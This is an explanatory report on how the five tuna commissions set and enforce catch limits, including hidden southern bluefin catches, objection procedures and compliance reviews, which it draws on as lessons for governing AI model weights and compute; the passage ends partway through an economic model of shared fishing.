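# Governing a resource that crosses every border: what tuna commissions show about controlling AI model weights and compute

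## What do tuna commissions govern, and what are model weights and compute?

Tuna commissions are intergovernmental bodies that set the rules for tuna fishing in an ocean region or for one species. There are five, officially called regional fisheries management organisations. Governments founded the oldest in 1949. According to the Tuna Compliance Network (2026), an informal forum for compliance officials at the five bodies, the commissions together cover 91 percent of the world's oceans, involve 107 countries and other participants, and manage fish worth almost $10 billion a year at landing.

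The commissions' record is relevant to newer efforts by governments to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through two of its ingredients, model weights and compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and compute is the processing power used to train and run it. Like tuna, both can move beyond the reach of the state that wants to control them.

### Why tuna need joint management

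Fisheries scientists count fish by stock, a population of one species that they can assess as a unit. A tuna stock may spawn in one country's waters, feed in another's and spend part of the year on the high seas, which belong to no country. If one country cuts its catch, boats elsewhere may therefore still catch the fish it spares.

Fishers caught 5.8 million tonnes of the main commercial tuna species in 2024, the trade magazine The Grocer reported, and 58 percent of it was skipjack, the usual canned tuna. About 68 percent of the yearly harvest comes from the Pacific, 22 percent from the Indian Ocean and the rest from the Atlantic and Mediterranean, according to *Understanding Regional Fisheries Management Organizations (RFMOs)*, a guide from the western Pacific commission (WCPFC).

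The 97 percent figure in *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026), an announcement by the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, is ten percentage points higher than in March 2025. This figure weights each stock by the tonnage caught, so a small stock can be in serious trouble with little effect on it. Of the 23 major stocks, 74 percent are at a healthy level, and the other six or so supply only about 3 percent of the catch.

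### The law of the high seas

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish within 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) of its coast. It decides the allowable catch in this exclusive economic zone and must give other states access to any surplus that its own fleet cannot take. For tuna and other highly migratory species, the coastal state and the states whose nationals fish in the region must also cooperate to conserve the fish, both inside the zone and beyond it. Where no suitable organisation exists, they must set one up.

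The high seas lie beyond the zones. No state may claim sovereignty there, and every state's nationals may fish, subject to that state's treaty obligations and a duty to conserve. Legal order depends mostly on the flag state, which is the state where a ship's owner registers it and which gives the ship its nationality. Each state sets its own conditions for registration, although the United Nations convention calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. The flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, except in exceptional cases that treaties expressly provide for. In *Flag States*, Barnes describes this as primary power to make and enforce the law for a ship.

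As a result, a government that sees a foreign fishing vessel breaking the rules usually cannot arrest it. It can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and then take action "if appropriate". A warship may board a foreign vessel on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy, but not for overfishing. According to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing*, weak control by flag states is the root cause of illegal fishing, and some owners register their vessels in a country because its control is weak (a flag of convenience).

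The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), in force since 2001, made the duty to cooperate more specific. Where a commission manages a stock, a state whose vessels fish for it on the high seas must either join the commission or agree to apply its rules. A state that does neither must not authorise its vessels to catch those fish. The agreement also sets stricter duties for governments over vessels that fly their flags. A government may license a vessel for the high seas only if it can control that vessel effectively. It must enforce the rules wherever a violation occurs and set penalties that deprive offenders of their gains. Regional schemes can also allow other states to inspect its vessels.

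All of this binds only the states that have consented to the agreement. A state outside both the agreement and the relevant commission has, at most, the 1982 convention's looser duty to cooperate.

### The five commissions

The five tuna commissions developed separately and make decisions differently. The voting rules below come from *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures* (Schatz, 2024), a legal comparison of fisheries bodies.

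| Commission | Since | What it covers | How it adopts a measure | Can a member object and opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) | 1949 | Tuna in the eastern Pacific, out to about 150°W | Consensus | No |
| International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) | 1969 | About 30 species in the Atlantic and Mediterranean | Majority vote, two-thirds in some cases | Yes |
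| Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) | 1993 | Tuna and similar species in the Indian Ocean | Two-thirds majority | Yes |
| Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) | 1994 | One species, throughout its range | Consensus | No |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) | 2004 | Tuna and similar species in the western and central Pacific | Consensus on catch limits and shares; three-quarters majority in each of two chambers on other matters | No, but it can ask a panel to review the decision |

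### From scientific advice to compliance review

Each year, a commission's members first send in figures on catches and fishing effort. Scientists use them to estimate the size of each stock and its maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can support over the long run. They then compare the results with a limit reference point, which marks the edge of safe fishing, and a target reference point, which marks the state that managers want.

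Delegates then use the advice to set a total allowable catch, the tonnage that vessels may take from the stock in a year, though some measures restrict fishing effort instead. They can negotiate the limit each time or agree in advance on a formula. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and advocacy organisation, the southern bluefin commission adopted a formula in 2011 that ties the catch limit to measures of abundance. At the time, the stock had fallen to an estimated 5 percent of its unfished size. By 2020 it had reached 20 percent, fifteen years ahead of schedule, while the catch limit rose by 87 percent.

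The next step is allocation, the division of the total into national shares. The 1995 agreement has no formula for this, but it lists factors to consider for new members, including past fishing practice, contributions to research, the needs of coastal communities and the interests of developing states. A country with an old distant-water fleet and a country with a long coast and few boats will disagree about which factors matter most. In the Indian Ocean, members adopted a catch rule for skipjack in 2016 but by 2023 had still not agreed on how to divide the catch. Pew gives this as the main reason fishing exceeded the limit every year.

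Members then enforce the measures. Under the Atlantic convention, ICCAT (1966), a new measure takes effect six months after the commission notifies governments of it. The commission has no coastguard or criminal court, so each government has to write the measure into its own law, license its vessels, collect their catch reports and punish offenders. Each government also sends the commission a statement of what it has done.

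The cycle ends with a compliance review, in which members examine one another's reports. All five commissions now hold one. A 2023 comparison requested by the Tuna Compliance Network found that the reviews differed significantly in scope, use of data and how they classify obligations, and recommended stronger follow-up against members that fall short.

### Consensus and the right to object

Consensus means that no member formally objects to a decision, so every member has a veto. Schatz reports the usual criticism, that consensus produces the weakest measure everyone can accept and lets one member preserve the status quo. Schatz also reports the usual defence, that governments are more likely to accept what they have agreed to. Voting removes the veto, but a government may then face a rule it opposed.

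The objection procedure makes voting acceptable to members. In the Indian Ocean, a member has 120 days after notification to object to a new measure and need not give reasons. The measure then does not bind that member but still binds the others. The first objection extends the deadline by 60 days so that competitors can respond, since a fleet free of a restriction has an advantage over fleets that must observe it. Even members that voted for the measure may object. Objections to successive plans for Indian Ocean yellowfin have left three measures in force at once, with different catch limits for different members.

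Under the Indian Ocean commission's treaty, objections from more than a third of the members cancel a measure for everyone. In February 2023 the commission voted by secret ballot, 16 to 7 with one abstention, to restrict drifting fish aggregating devices, the floating objects that purse-seine vessels use to gather tuna. Eleven of the 30 members objected, the minimum needed, and by August the measure was void. This was the first such cancellation at any fisheries body. Some of the eleven had no fleet that the measure would have affected.

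The threat of an objection can be enough to stop a proposal. Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF (2023), which campaign against the objection procedure, reported that the European Union withdrew a proposal to strengthen high-seas boarding after China indicated that it would object.

The traditional argument for such a rule is that fishing states would not join a commission that could bind them against their will. Schatz thinks the 1995 agreement has weakened this argument, because a state that has ratified it loses access to the fish if it stays outside the commission. That seems right for those states, but the argument still applies to states that have not ratified. Members of the Atlantic commission have tried a compromise. The *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2019), published in the Official Journal of the European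 Union, would require an objector to justify its objection on one of four grounds and, as far as practicable, describe an alternative measure at least as effective. The protocol was not yet in force when Schatz wrote in 2024.

It is hard to say which system protects fish better, and Schatz notes a lack of in-depth empirical studies on the question. Southern bluefin recovered under a commission that works by consensus, so letting any member block a decision does not rule out success, at least where the commission manages a single species.

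### Model weights, chips and remote access

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, developers start with weights that are close to random and run the model over enormous quantities of text and other data, while a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights are a computer file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including by further training that removes its safeguards.

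With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send questions through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers, so the developer can monitor use and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies can then study and adapt the model without asking permission, but the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because a developer may release the weights and keep the training data and code private.

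Compute comes from specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most were developed from the graphics processors first made for video games. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the model for users, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per answer, but the total adds up over millions of users. Companies house the chips in data centres, large buildings with high-capacity power supplies, cooling and fast connections between the machines.

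Through remote access, a company in one country can rent chips in another. It sends its data and programs over a network and gets back the results, which may include the weights of a model it trained there, without any chip crossing a border. The renter has much more freedom than a customer who puts questions to somebody else's closed model, because the renter chooses what the chips compute.

No international commission governs weights or compute. No treaty sets a total for either, divides it into national shares, or provides for a yearly review of whether countries kept to their shares. Existing controls, which include export rules for advanced chips, are set by individual countries or by the European Union. Each government applies them within its own jurisdiction and asks or presses others to follow.

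It is uncertain whether joint controls would work better, but tuna fishing offers several decades of evidence on four relevant questions: whether governments comply with limits they have agreed to, whether states free-ride by gaining from others' restraint while showing none themselves, whether documents that travel with goods can keep illegal ones off the market, and how easily owners can escape the rules by changing a ship's flag.

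## Do member governments keep to the catch limits they agree?

Compliance with tuna catch limits varies widely between stocks and over time. For at least fifteen years, longline vessels caught far more southern bluefin than the agreed limits allowed, and official statistics showed almost none of the excess. In the eastern Atlantic, governments set bluefin limits above scientific advice and then let their fleets exceed them, but they later reduced catches and the stock grew. Atlantic yellowfin catches have exceeded the limit for twelve years in a row, and the published figures show the excess.

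Overcatch is the tonnage caught above a country's share or above the total allowable catch. Anyone can calculate it by subtracting the limit from the reported catch, unless fleets hide some of what they catch. The official figures then appear to show compliance, and investigators need evidence other than the fleets' own reports.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is a long-lived, valuable fish of the southern oceans, and people in Japan eat most of the catch as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand began limiting their catches informally in 1985, before founding a commission. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) reports that the limits first restricted Japan's longline fleet in 1989, after the total was cut by about half. Until then, the fleet had reported that it could not catch its full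 share. The paper draws mainly on the commission's meeting reports. Polacheck and Davies both worked for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Australia was a party to the dispute that followed.

Suspicions of unreported catch arose within a few years of the 1989 cut. The first direct evidence came in December 1996, when a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime fishing ground that the Japanese government had closed. Observers identified 40 as Japanese and several as Korean, and could not identify the rest. South Korea was not yet a member of the commission. The flight covered a limited area on one day, so nobody could use it to estimate the yearly unreported catch. Japan added some regulations for its fleet, but the commission took no substantive steps to verify catches independently.

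The commission's scientists agreed that the true catch was a major uncertainty, but the subject was too sensitive for them to agree on how much was hidden. Some stock assessments therefore assumed extra catch, while others used only official statistics. An analysis of Japanese market data reached the scientific committee in the late 1990s, but its authors withdrew it over doubts about the data. In 2005 the Australian government commissioned a new analysis, partly because of documents from its fishing industry. Australia and Japan then agreed to an independent review, which reported in 2006, almost ten years after the flight.

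#### How the review estimated the hidden catch

The reviewers counted fish at the point of sale. More than 14 wholesale markets in Japan auctioned whole southern bluefin, and many of them kept statistics. The largest was Tsukiji in Tokyo. In outline, the calculation was:

*hidden catch = longline-caught fish sold in Japan − other fleets' reported catch − Japan's reported catch*

The first term was the hardest to establish. Supermarket chains bought some tuna directly, so the auction totals left it out. Other fish passed through more than one market and were counted twice. Farmed tuna from Australia went through the same auctions as wild fish. Vessels stayed at sea for long periods and traders could store frozen tuna for several years, so tuna sold in one year might have been caught in an earlier one. To account for the delay, the commission's scientists assumed that traders sold each year's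 catch over the following two years, about 70 percent in one and 30 percent in the other.

The reviewers could not settle all of these points and gave two sets of estimates. Both showed a very large gap, about 178,000 tonnes for 1985 to 2005. From 1994 to 2005, with the commission in place, sales exceeded the members' agreed shares by about 133,000 tonnes, or roughly 11,000 tonnes a year, which is more than half of today's limit for all members together. From 1990, the hidden catch was larger overall than Japan's whole reported catch, and in some years more than twice as large.

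The timing supports the finding. For 1984 to 1988, before the limit restricted Japan's fleet, the same method gives a gap of between −3 and 7 percent of the reported catch, depending on the estimate. If the method exaggerated sales, those early years should show a large gap too. However, Polacheck and Davies point out that the small early gap depends on the assumed share of direct sales. If that share was higher than the reviewers thought, fleets were also hiding fish for most of the 1980s, when they had no quota to evade. Tax might have been a motive, but nobody has shown that it was.

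Market statistics also cannot show which boats caught the fish. Polacheck and Davies follow the commission's scientists in assuming that Japanese longliners took a significant proportion of them. Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for the 2005 season, and in a 2007 newspaper interview a representative of its tuna industry acknowledged unreported catches. There were no reports of large non-member fleets on the main fishing grounds. The review remains confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check the calculation.

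#### Why logbooks and observers missed it

Skippers fill in their vessels' logbooks, and those who are over quota have a reason to leave fish out. It is more surprising that observers did not notice the underreporting. Australian and New Zealand observers had sailed on Japanese longliners in their own countries' waters for years, and observers from all three countries had sailed on the high seas from 1991 to 1994. Polacheck and Davies compared the observers' records from the Australian and high-seas programmes with the logbooks and found that vessels tended to report slightly higher catch rates than the observers did. If legal fishing alone had produced the hidden fish, the vessels' actual catch rates would in some years have been two to three times those they reported.

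The crews seem unlikely to have fished badly on purpose when an observer was aboard, because Australian officials inspected the freezers before and after trips, and in recent years New Zealand had placed observers on nearly every vessel.

A more plausible explanation is that the observers saw the legal fishery and the hidden catch came from elsewhere. The official season covered at most 36 percent of the days on which Japan's registered southern bluefin vessels could have fished, which left plenty of time for the sort of fishing that the 1996 flight had found. Another possible source was an area of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed to longliners. Reported fishing there rose sharply after 1989, supposedly for bigeye tuna. The two species are hard to tell apart once gilled, gutted and frozen, so a skipper could have logged southern bluefin as bigeye.

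Neither explanation has been proved. The commission's scientists thought the most realistic assumption was that between a quarter and three-quarters of the hidden fish came from reported fishing on the main grounds, which fits poorly with the observer records. *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck, 2012) re-examined the evidence and called for minimum standards for checking catches, fishing effort and landings. Japanese logbooks are central to assessments of most major tuna stocks, so the same weakness could affect estimates for other species.

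#### The quota cut and the recovery

In 2006 the commission cut Japan's yearly quota by about half, one of the heaviest consequences in the tuna commissions' record. The cut followed a finding which Japan itself had agreed to investigate.

The stock has grown a good deal since then. According to the southern bluefin commission, CCSBT, the 2026 assessment put its reproductive output at 28 percent of the unfished level, with a range of 21 to 37 percent. The 2023 figure was 23 percent. Fishing pressure is about 55 percent of the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Members reported catching 18,891 tonnes in 2025, against a limit of 20,647. Ending most of the hidden catch probably helped, given how large that catch was, but no study separates this effect from the effects of lower official limits or good breeding years.

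The formula that the commission adopted in 2011 is a management procedure. To develop one, scientists build several computer models of the stock, each with different assumptions, for example about breeding or past catches. They simulate many years of fishing under each candidate formula, and members choose one that performs acceptably across the models. Scientists then enter new data into the formula at fixed intervals to calculate the next catch limit.

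The latest calculation gave a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. This is 3,000 tonnes more than the current limit, the largest increase the formula permits. The scientists can depart from the result in "exceptional circumstances", and in 2026 they decided that an unusually high catch rate for the previous year qualified. They kept the result anyway because they judged the risk to the stock low, and CCSBT members adopted it. The aim is a 50 percent chance that reproductive output will exceed 30 percent of its unfished level by 2035. Projections now show the stock reaching this point by 2028.

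Setting the yearly catch limit by formula reduces bargaining, but the formula depends on honest data. The commission had adopted an earlier formula but had not yet used it when the market review cast doubt on the logbook catch rates it relied on.

Other commissions are moving the same way. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new harvest strategy* (De Augustinis, 2026) describes a formula that the eastern Pacific commission adopted in September 2026 after ten years of research and mediation. Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2.6 percent of its historic population about a decade earlier but has since recovered substantially under a rebuilding plan. The formula allows slightly higher catches now and reduces them automatically if the stock declines again. At the same meeting, members failed to agree on a similar arrangement for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack.

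### Eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna

The eastern stock of Atlantic bluefin tuna, which spawns in the Mediterranean, has supplied coastal fisheries for thousands of years, but demand from Japan rose sharply in the 1980s as catches of southern bluefin fell. In *The Eastern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Lazat and Bjørndal (2016) report that more than 25 countries fished the stock and estimate that it came close to collapse in the early 2000s.

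In this fishery, governments both set the limit too high and failed to enforce it. In 2006 the Atlantic commission's scientists advised a catch of no more than about 15,000 tonnes. The commission set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the scientists later estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes that year, roughly twice the limit and four times what they had advised.

Much of the pressure to overfish came from having too many boats. European subsidies had paid for larger and better-equipped vessels, and Lazat and Bjørndal report that a large vessel loses money if it catches less than 50 tonnes in a season. There were still too many boats after the worst overfishing had ended. In 2013 Turkey had 302 bluefin vessels and a quota of 557 tonnes, enough to keep about eleven large vessels profitable. Officially, nine vessels fished and the other 293 "assisted". Tunisia had 21 boats with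 permits for 50 tonnes each, but a single haul could bring in 100 to 200 tonnes. The commission encouraged crews to return the excess to the sea, but few were likely to do so when the fish were worth around $30 a kilogram or more.

Fish farming made the catch harder to measure. Purse-seine vessels, which encircle schools with a net, transfer live bluefin to sea cages, where farmers fatten them for the Japanese market. By one 2010 estimate, 99 percent of the purse-seine catch went to farms. These fish left the wild stock when they were caught but appeared in landing records only later, at a different weight.

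#### The threatened trade ban and the cuts

The Atlantic commission adopted a fifteen-year recovery plan for bluefin in 2006, with closed seasons, gear restrictions, catch limits and closer monitoring of vessels. The early limits were well above what scientists had advised. In 2009 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). A foundation that supported the proposal said the stock's total weight had fallen 74 percent between 1970 and 2007. A ban would have cut the fleets off from Japan, their main market.

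While the proposed trade ban was pending, the commission lowered the catch limit from 22,000 tonnes in 2009 to 13,500 for 2010. Governments rejected the ban in March 2010, but the commission still cut the limit slightly, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011, less than half the limit of four years earlier. It is difficult to prove that the threat of a ban caused the cuts, because the scientific advice was also getting more pessimistic and environmental groups were campaigning hard. But the commission had known for years that its limits exceeded the advice, and it made the deepest cut when its members risked losing their market.

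The limit has since nearly quadrupled. Europêche's *ICCAT* (2025), a statement from the European Union's fishing-industry association, reports that members agreed on 48,403 tonnes in November 2025, an increase of almost 20 percent. This was the highest figure the scientists had recommended. The commission now sets this limit too with the help of a management procedure, which uses measures of abundance instead of the full stock assessment.

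#### What caused the recovery?

Lower quotas, stricter enforcement and good spawning years may all have contributed, and they overlapped. The fleets caught about twice the limit in 2007, so on its own a lower limit would only have increased the overcatch. The cuts mattered because governments also shortened the season, monitored vessels and tightened checks on the bluefin trade. Enforcement is still costly. The European Union's plan for 2026 includes at least 551 days of control and inspection at sea and 35 surveillance flights, according to ICCAT's *Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026).

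There is also evidence that luck helped the bluefin recover. In the data that Lazat and Bjørndal use, the weight of spawning fish was lowest in 2001, at about 149,000 tonnes, several years before the recovery plan, and had risen to 585,000 tonnes by 2013. Bluefin mature at about four years old, so if unusually many young fish survived in the 1990s and early 2000s, they would have joined the spawning stock at about the right time to produce this growth.

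Stock models show a surge of young bluefin from 1990 to the early 2000s, but scientists are not sure it was real. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species Group* (2026) notes that it coincides with the period of known illegal catches. A model has to include enough fish to account for the catch, so a very large catch figure may lead it to estimate extra young fish, even when none of the other data show them. The group suggested comparing the estimates with fish sizes and ages from the western Atlantic, where a real surge might also have left traces.

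The fall in catches deserves more of the credit for the recovery if the pulse was partly an artefact, because the recovery plan then had less help from a large generation that was already growing up. Either way, the growth has lasted too long for a single pulse to explain easily. The group's preliminary results show that spawning weight rose by about 21 percent between 2021 and 2024, when the limits were already around three times the 2011 level. The group puts the probability of overfishing in 2024 at 1.8 percent. Lower fishing pressure is probably the main reason the recovery has continued, while good spawning years may explain much of its speed.

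The same results give some reason for caution about the new limit. The estimated number of young fish entering the stock from 2020 to 2023 was about 30 percent lower than in the previous four years, and fishing pressure had risen by 9 or 10 percent. Scientists also cannot use the models to determine how large the stock is compared with the size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. The models are too uncertain, partly because poor reporting during the years of illegal fishing in the 1990s and 2000s means nobody knows exactly how much fishers caught.

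### Atlantic yellowfin tuna

Atlantic yellowfin has a limit of 110,000 tonnes a year, but members have never divided it into binding national shares. Catches have averaged about 141,000 tonnes, 28 percent over the limit, according to the commission's chief scientist in ICCAT's *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 1* (2026). The estimate for 2025 was about 140,000 tonnes. Other restrictions, including a closed season for fish aggregating devices, have not been enough to keep catches within the limit.

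No government has formally broken its quota, because the total catch limit is not divided into national quotas. Japan made this point at the May 2026 meeting, adding that the basic problem was the lack of an effective way to enforce the total. Without national shares to compare catches against, a compliance committee can establish that the combined catch was 31,000 tonnes over the limit, but it has no basis for asking any particular member to make up for the excess.

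Several governments responded to the overshoot by proposing a higher limit. Guatemala and seven other Latin American and Caribbean members suggested 130,000 tonnes, which they described as a gradual adjustment because catches already exceeded the limit. The European Union proposed 125,000. Under existing projections, a limit of 125,000 tonnes has a 55 percent chance of leaving the stock healthy and free of overfishing in 2034. At 129,000 the chance falls to about 50 percent, although the scientific committee had not reviewed this figure. Both estimates depend on assumptions about catches since 2023, and catches above the limit would lower the chances.

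Scientists may therefore be able to justify a higher limit that boats would still exceed. Even 130,000 tonnes is about 10,000 less than the recent catch, so somebody has to fish less, and members disagree about who. They tried again to settle this at the annual meeting in November 2026. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that they failed, after twelve consecutive years of catches above the limit. Europêche complained that no common text had circulated until the eve of the last day. Scientists will assess the stock again in 2027, and if they recommend a lower limit, members will have even less to share out.

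Indian Ocean skipjack has the same problem despite its catch formula. A formula can determine how much fishing a stock can sustain, but each government still needs its own catch limit to enforce.

### How healthy are tuna stocks overall?

Stock health is an imperfect guide to compliance. A stock can grow while fleets exceed a cautious limit, or shrink while they comply fully with one that governments set too high. Still, the wider figures show that poor compliance has not led to a general collapse of tuna stocks.

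Fisheries scientists call a stock overfished when too few fish remain, and say it is experiencing overfishing when boats are currently taking too many. A stock can remain overfished for years after catches fall. In the commissions' most recent assessments, 16 of 23 major stocks are not overfished, according to the blog World Tuna Day (2026). The other seven, or 30 percent, are overfished or in an uncertain state. But almost 100 percent of the world's tuna catch comes from stocks without current overfishing, as ISSF reported in February 2026.

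Management has also improved by a stricter measure, the Marine Stewardship Council's standard for certifying sustainable fisheries, which covers both the state of a stock and how governments manage it. ISSF's *More Tuna Stocks Meet MSC Sustainability Criteria in 2026 Assessment* (2026) reports that 16 of the 23 stocks passed, up from 12 in the previous edition.

### How much tuna goes unreported in the Pacific?

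The western and central Pacific has the world's largest tuna fishery and the most detailed estimate of illegal, unreported and unregulated catch. In 2021 the consultancy MRAG estimated this catch at 184,000 to 201,000 tonnes a year, worth $312 million to $358 million. Its 2016 estimate was 277,000 to 338,000 tonnes. MRAG used better data and a more detailed method in 2021, so the lower estimate does not necessarily mean that this catch declined.

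Unlicensed boats accounted for only about 5 percent of the 2021 total, or some 10,000 tonnes. The rest came from misreporting, breaches of licence conditions, and offences after the catch, such as illegal transfers between ships. These offences mostly involve authorised vessels, so inspections that target only unlicensed boats would miss nearly all of the total.

The largest item, about 72 percent, was misreporting by purse-seine vessels, and there is a serious dispute about whether it belongs in the total. ISSF's *Setting the Record Straight on IUU Fishing in the Western and Central Pacific*, by the fisheries scientist John Hampton, argues that most of these discrepancies are honest errors. Crews lift tuna aboard in large scoops that hold several species, and they have to estimate the weight and species mix. Every purse seiner in the region must carry an observer, and scientists use the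 observers' samples to correct the figures.

Hampton's argument is persuasive for purse seiners, at least on intent. Removing the whole category would leave about 50,000 to 55,000 tonnes. He was for years chief fisheries scientist of the Pacific Community, the regional body that assesses the stocks, so he knows the data well but is also defending a system he helped build. He does not extend the argument to longliners. Their crews handle fish one at a time and should be able to report them accurately, yet MRAG found persistent underreporting of bigeye tuna and billfish. The commission requires observers on only 5 percent of longline fishing. Longliners also hid the southern bluefin catch.

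### What happens to members that break the rules?

A compliance committee of delegates from the member governments carries out each commission's review. The committee's staff collect catch reports, vessel lists, inspection results and other documents, compare them with the rules, and list apparent breaches. Members answer questions about their own entries. The committee then recommends to the full commission whether a government needs help or should face some consequence. Governments in effect judge one another, often while negotiating quotas with the same people.

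The Pew Charitable Trusts compared the process at four commissions in 2024 and found recent improvements and remaining gaps at all of them.

| Commission | What the process included by 2024 | What Pew wanted added |
|---|---|---|
| WCPFC (western and central Pacific) | "Audit points" that spell out what each measure requires | Set corrective actions and full access for civil-society observers |
| IATTC (eastern Pacific) | A procedure to classify breaches and assign follow-up, such as written updates | A list of serious breaches with a response to each |
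| IOTC (Indian Ocean) | A compliance status for every member and a list of follow-up actions | Corrective actions, including incentives and sanctions |
| ICCAT (Atlantic) | A schedule that grades breaches by severity and sets out responses | Better ways to assess whether members meet their obligations |

The southern bluefin commission (CCSBT) publishes an unusually detailed record. In a paper for its October 2025 compliance meeting, the secretariat marked each member against dozens of obligations, from monthly catch reports to vessel authorisation, and explained the failures in footnotes. Every member reported a catch below its limit in the latest complete season. Most of the faults were late, missing or inconsistent documents. Missing documents may matter more than they seem to, because the official reports in the 1990s had also shown members within their limits.

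Indonesia is the clearest recent case of a penalty for overcatch. It exceeded its limit in 2019 and 2020 by a combined 457 tonnes and agreed to repay the fish by catching less between 2022 and 2026. Until then it may not carry unused quota into the next year. But the commission also granted it a special allowance of 130 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026, subject to a yearly review of its compliance. Members may have had good reasons to allow more fish to a developing country with many small boats, but the allowance adds up to 390 tonnes, which offsets most of the repayment.

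Even full repayment is a weak deterrent. Suppose a fleet catches 100 tonnes over its limit and has a 50 percent chance of being detected. If it must give back one tonne for each extra tonne, it can expect to give back 50 tonnes and keep 50. To remove that expected gain, the commission would have to demand two tonnes for each extra tonne or detect every case. Repayment is a reasonable remedy when a government promptly reports an honest mistake, but it works poorly when somebody has tried to hide the catch.

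The commission has less leverage over a government that does not reply. It asked South Africa for a plan to correct its reporting failures. South Africa missed a deadline in 2023 and submitted the plan on the last day of 2024. It then stopped answering the secretariat's messages about the plan, so nobody could tell whether South Africa had carried it out. The European Union attended no meetings of the commission in 2024 and declined to attend the 2025 compliance and annual meetings, citing limited resources, other international commitments and the lack of an active southern bluefin fishery.

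#### The Atlantic reforms

The Atlantic commission has a harder job, with 56 members and rules for about 30 species. Its committee chair writes to governments asking them to explain apparent breaches. The 2025 letters listed by ICCAT (2025) include ones to Türkiye, Venezuela, and St Vincent and the Grenadines about exceeding their catch limits, a problem described as "recurring" in St Vincent's case. As of early November that year, the list gave reply dates for Türkiye and Venezuela but none for St Vincent.

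In 2022 the commission adopted its schedule of responses to breaches, graded by severity. Three years later, Europêche wrote that the system still had no clear summary of breaches and no mechanism for following them up. The association represents companies that compete with less closely regulated fleets, so it has an interest in tougher enforcement against others, but governments have made similar complaints. According to ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of the Conservation and Management Measures Compliance Committee* (2026), Japan said at a June 2026 meeting that a follow-up mechanism existed but was not fully functioning. The European Union added that the summary tables did not show how severe each breach was, which made the schedule difficult to apply.

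In November 2025, members had endorsed a proposal to streamline and strengthen the process. By June they were still working on the details, including which rules to review every year and which to review every two or three. Delegates also complained about the number of documents, which was a particular burden for small delegations. One idea was to let governments comment on draft compliance tables two months before the annual meeting, so that delegates could spend the meeting deciding how to respond to breaches.

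*Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026), by the campaign groups Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF, welcomed these reforms but asked for more, including a scheme for inspectors to board vessels on the high seas. Shark League's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Takes Inadequate Wait-and-See Approach to Shark Conservation* (2026), a statement by conservation groups, reports that the committee agreed at the November 2026 meeting to take stronger action in 2027 against non-compliant members, potentially going as far as retention bans, which forbid a country's vessels to keep a species they catch. The groups had asked for this change.

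Sharks will be an early test, because fleets catch them alongside tuna and must report those they throw back. Most members, including four of the ten that catch the most, reported no discarded sharks between 2016 and 2024. The committee has agreed to examine reports that look suspiciously low. If it does, it will be treating a zero as a possible sign of concealment. The southern bluefin commission did not treat its members' catch figures with similar suspicion until 2006.

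## Why do states free-ride on a shared stock, and what reduces it?

When a government tells its fleet to leave a tonne of tuna in the water, its boats have a tonne less to sell, but every fleet that fishes the stock shares the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride. Economists have modelled this problem since about 1980 and find that when more states fish a stock, they could gain more by cooperating but are less likely to keep cooperating. Some tuna agreements have lasted better than these models predict, notably where members could stop uncooperative fleets from fishing the stock or selling their catch.

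### The fish war

The standard model comes from *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980). In it, two countries fish one stock year after year, and each knows that its catch affects how many fish both will find later. Other economists soon extended the model to any number of countries.

The model uses a scale on which 1 is the size of the unfished stock. Each year the countries take their catches and the remaining fish breed:

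*next year's stock = (fish left in the water)^a*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means faster recovery. If *a* is 0.5 and the countries leave 0.25, the stock is back at 0.5 the following year. A country's benefit from a catch is the logarithm of that catch, so each extra tonne is worth less than the one before. The country values next year's benefit at a fraction *b* of the same benefit today. In the example below, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.9.

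Suppose each country takes a fixed fraction of the stock every year. The value of a stock *x* to a country, counting all future years, is then *K* ln *x* plus a constant. Here *K* = 1 + *abK*, where the 1 comes from this year's catch and *abK* from all later ones, so *K* = 1/(1 − *ab*).

Now let *c* be the country's own catch and *R* the fish that all countries together leave behind. One more unit of catch is worth 1/*c* today and costs *abK*/*R* in the future. The country does best where the two are equal:

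*R = c × ab/(1 − ab)*

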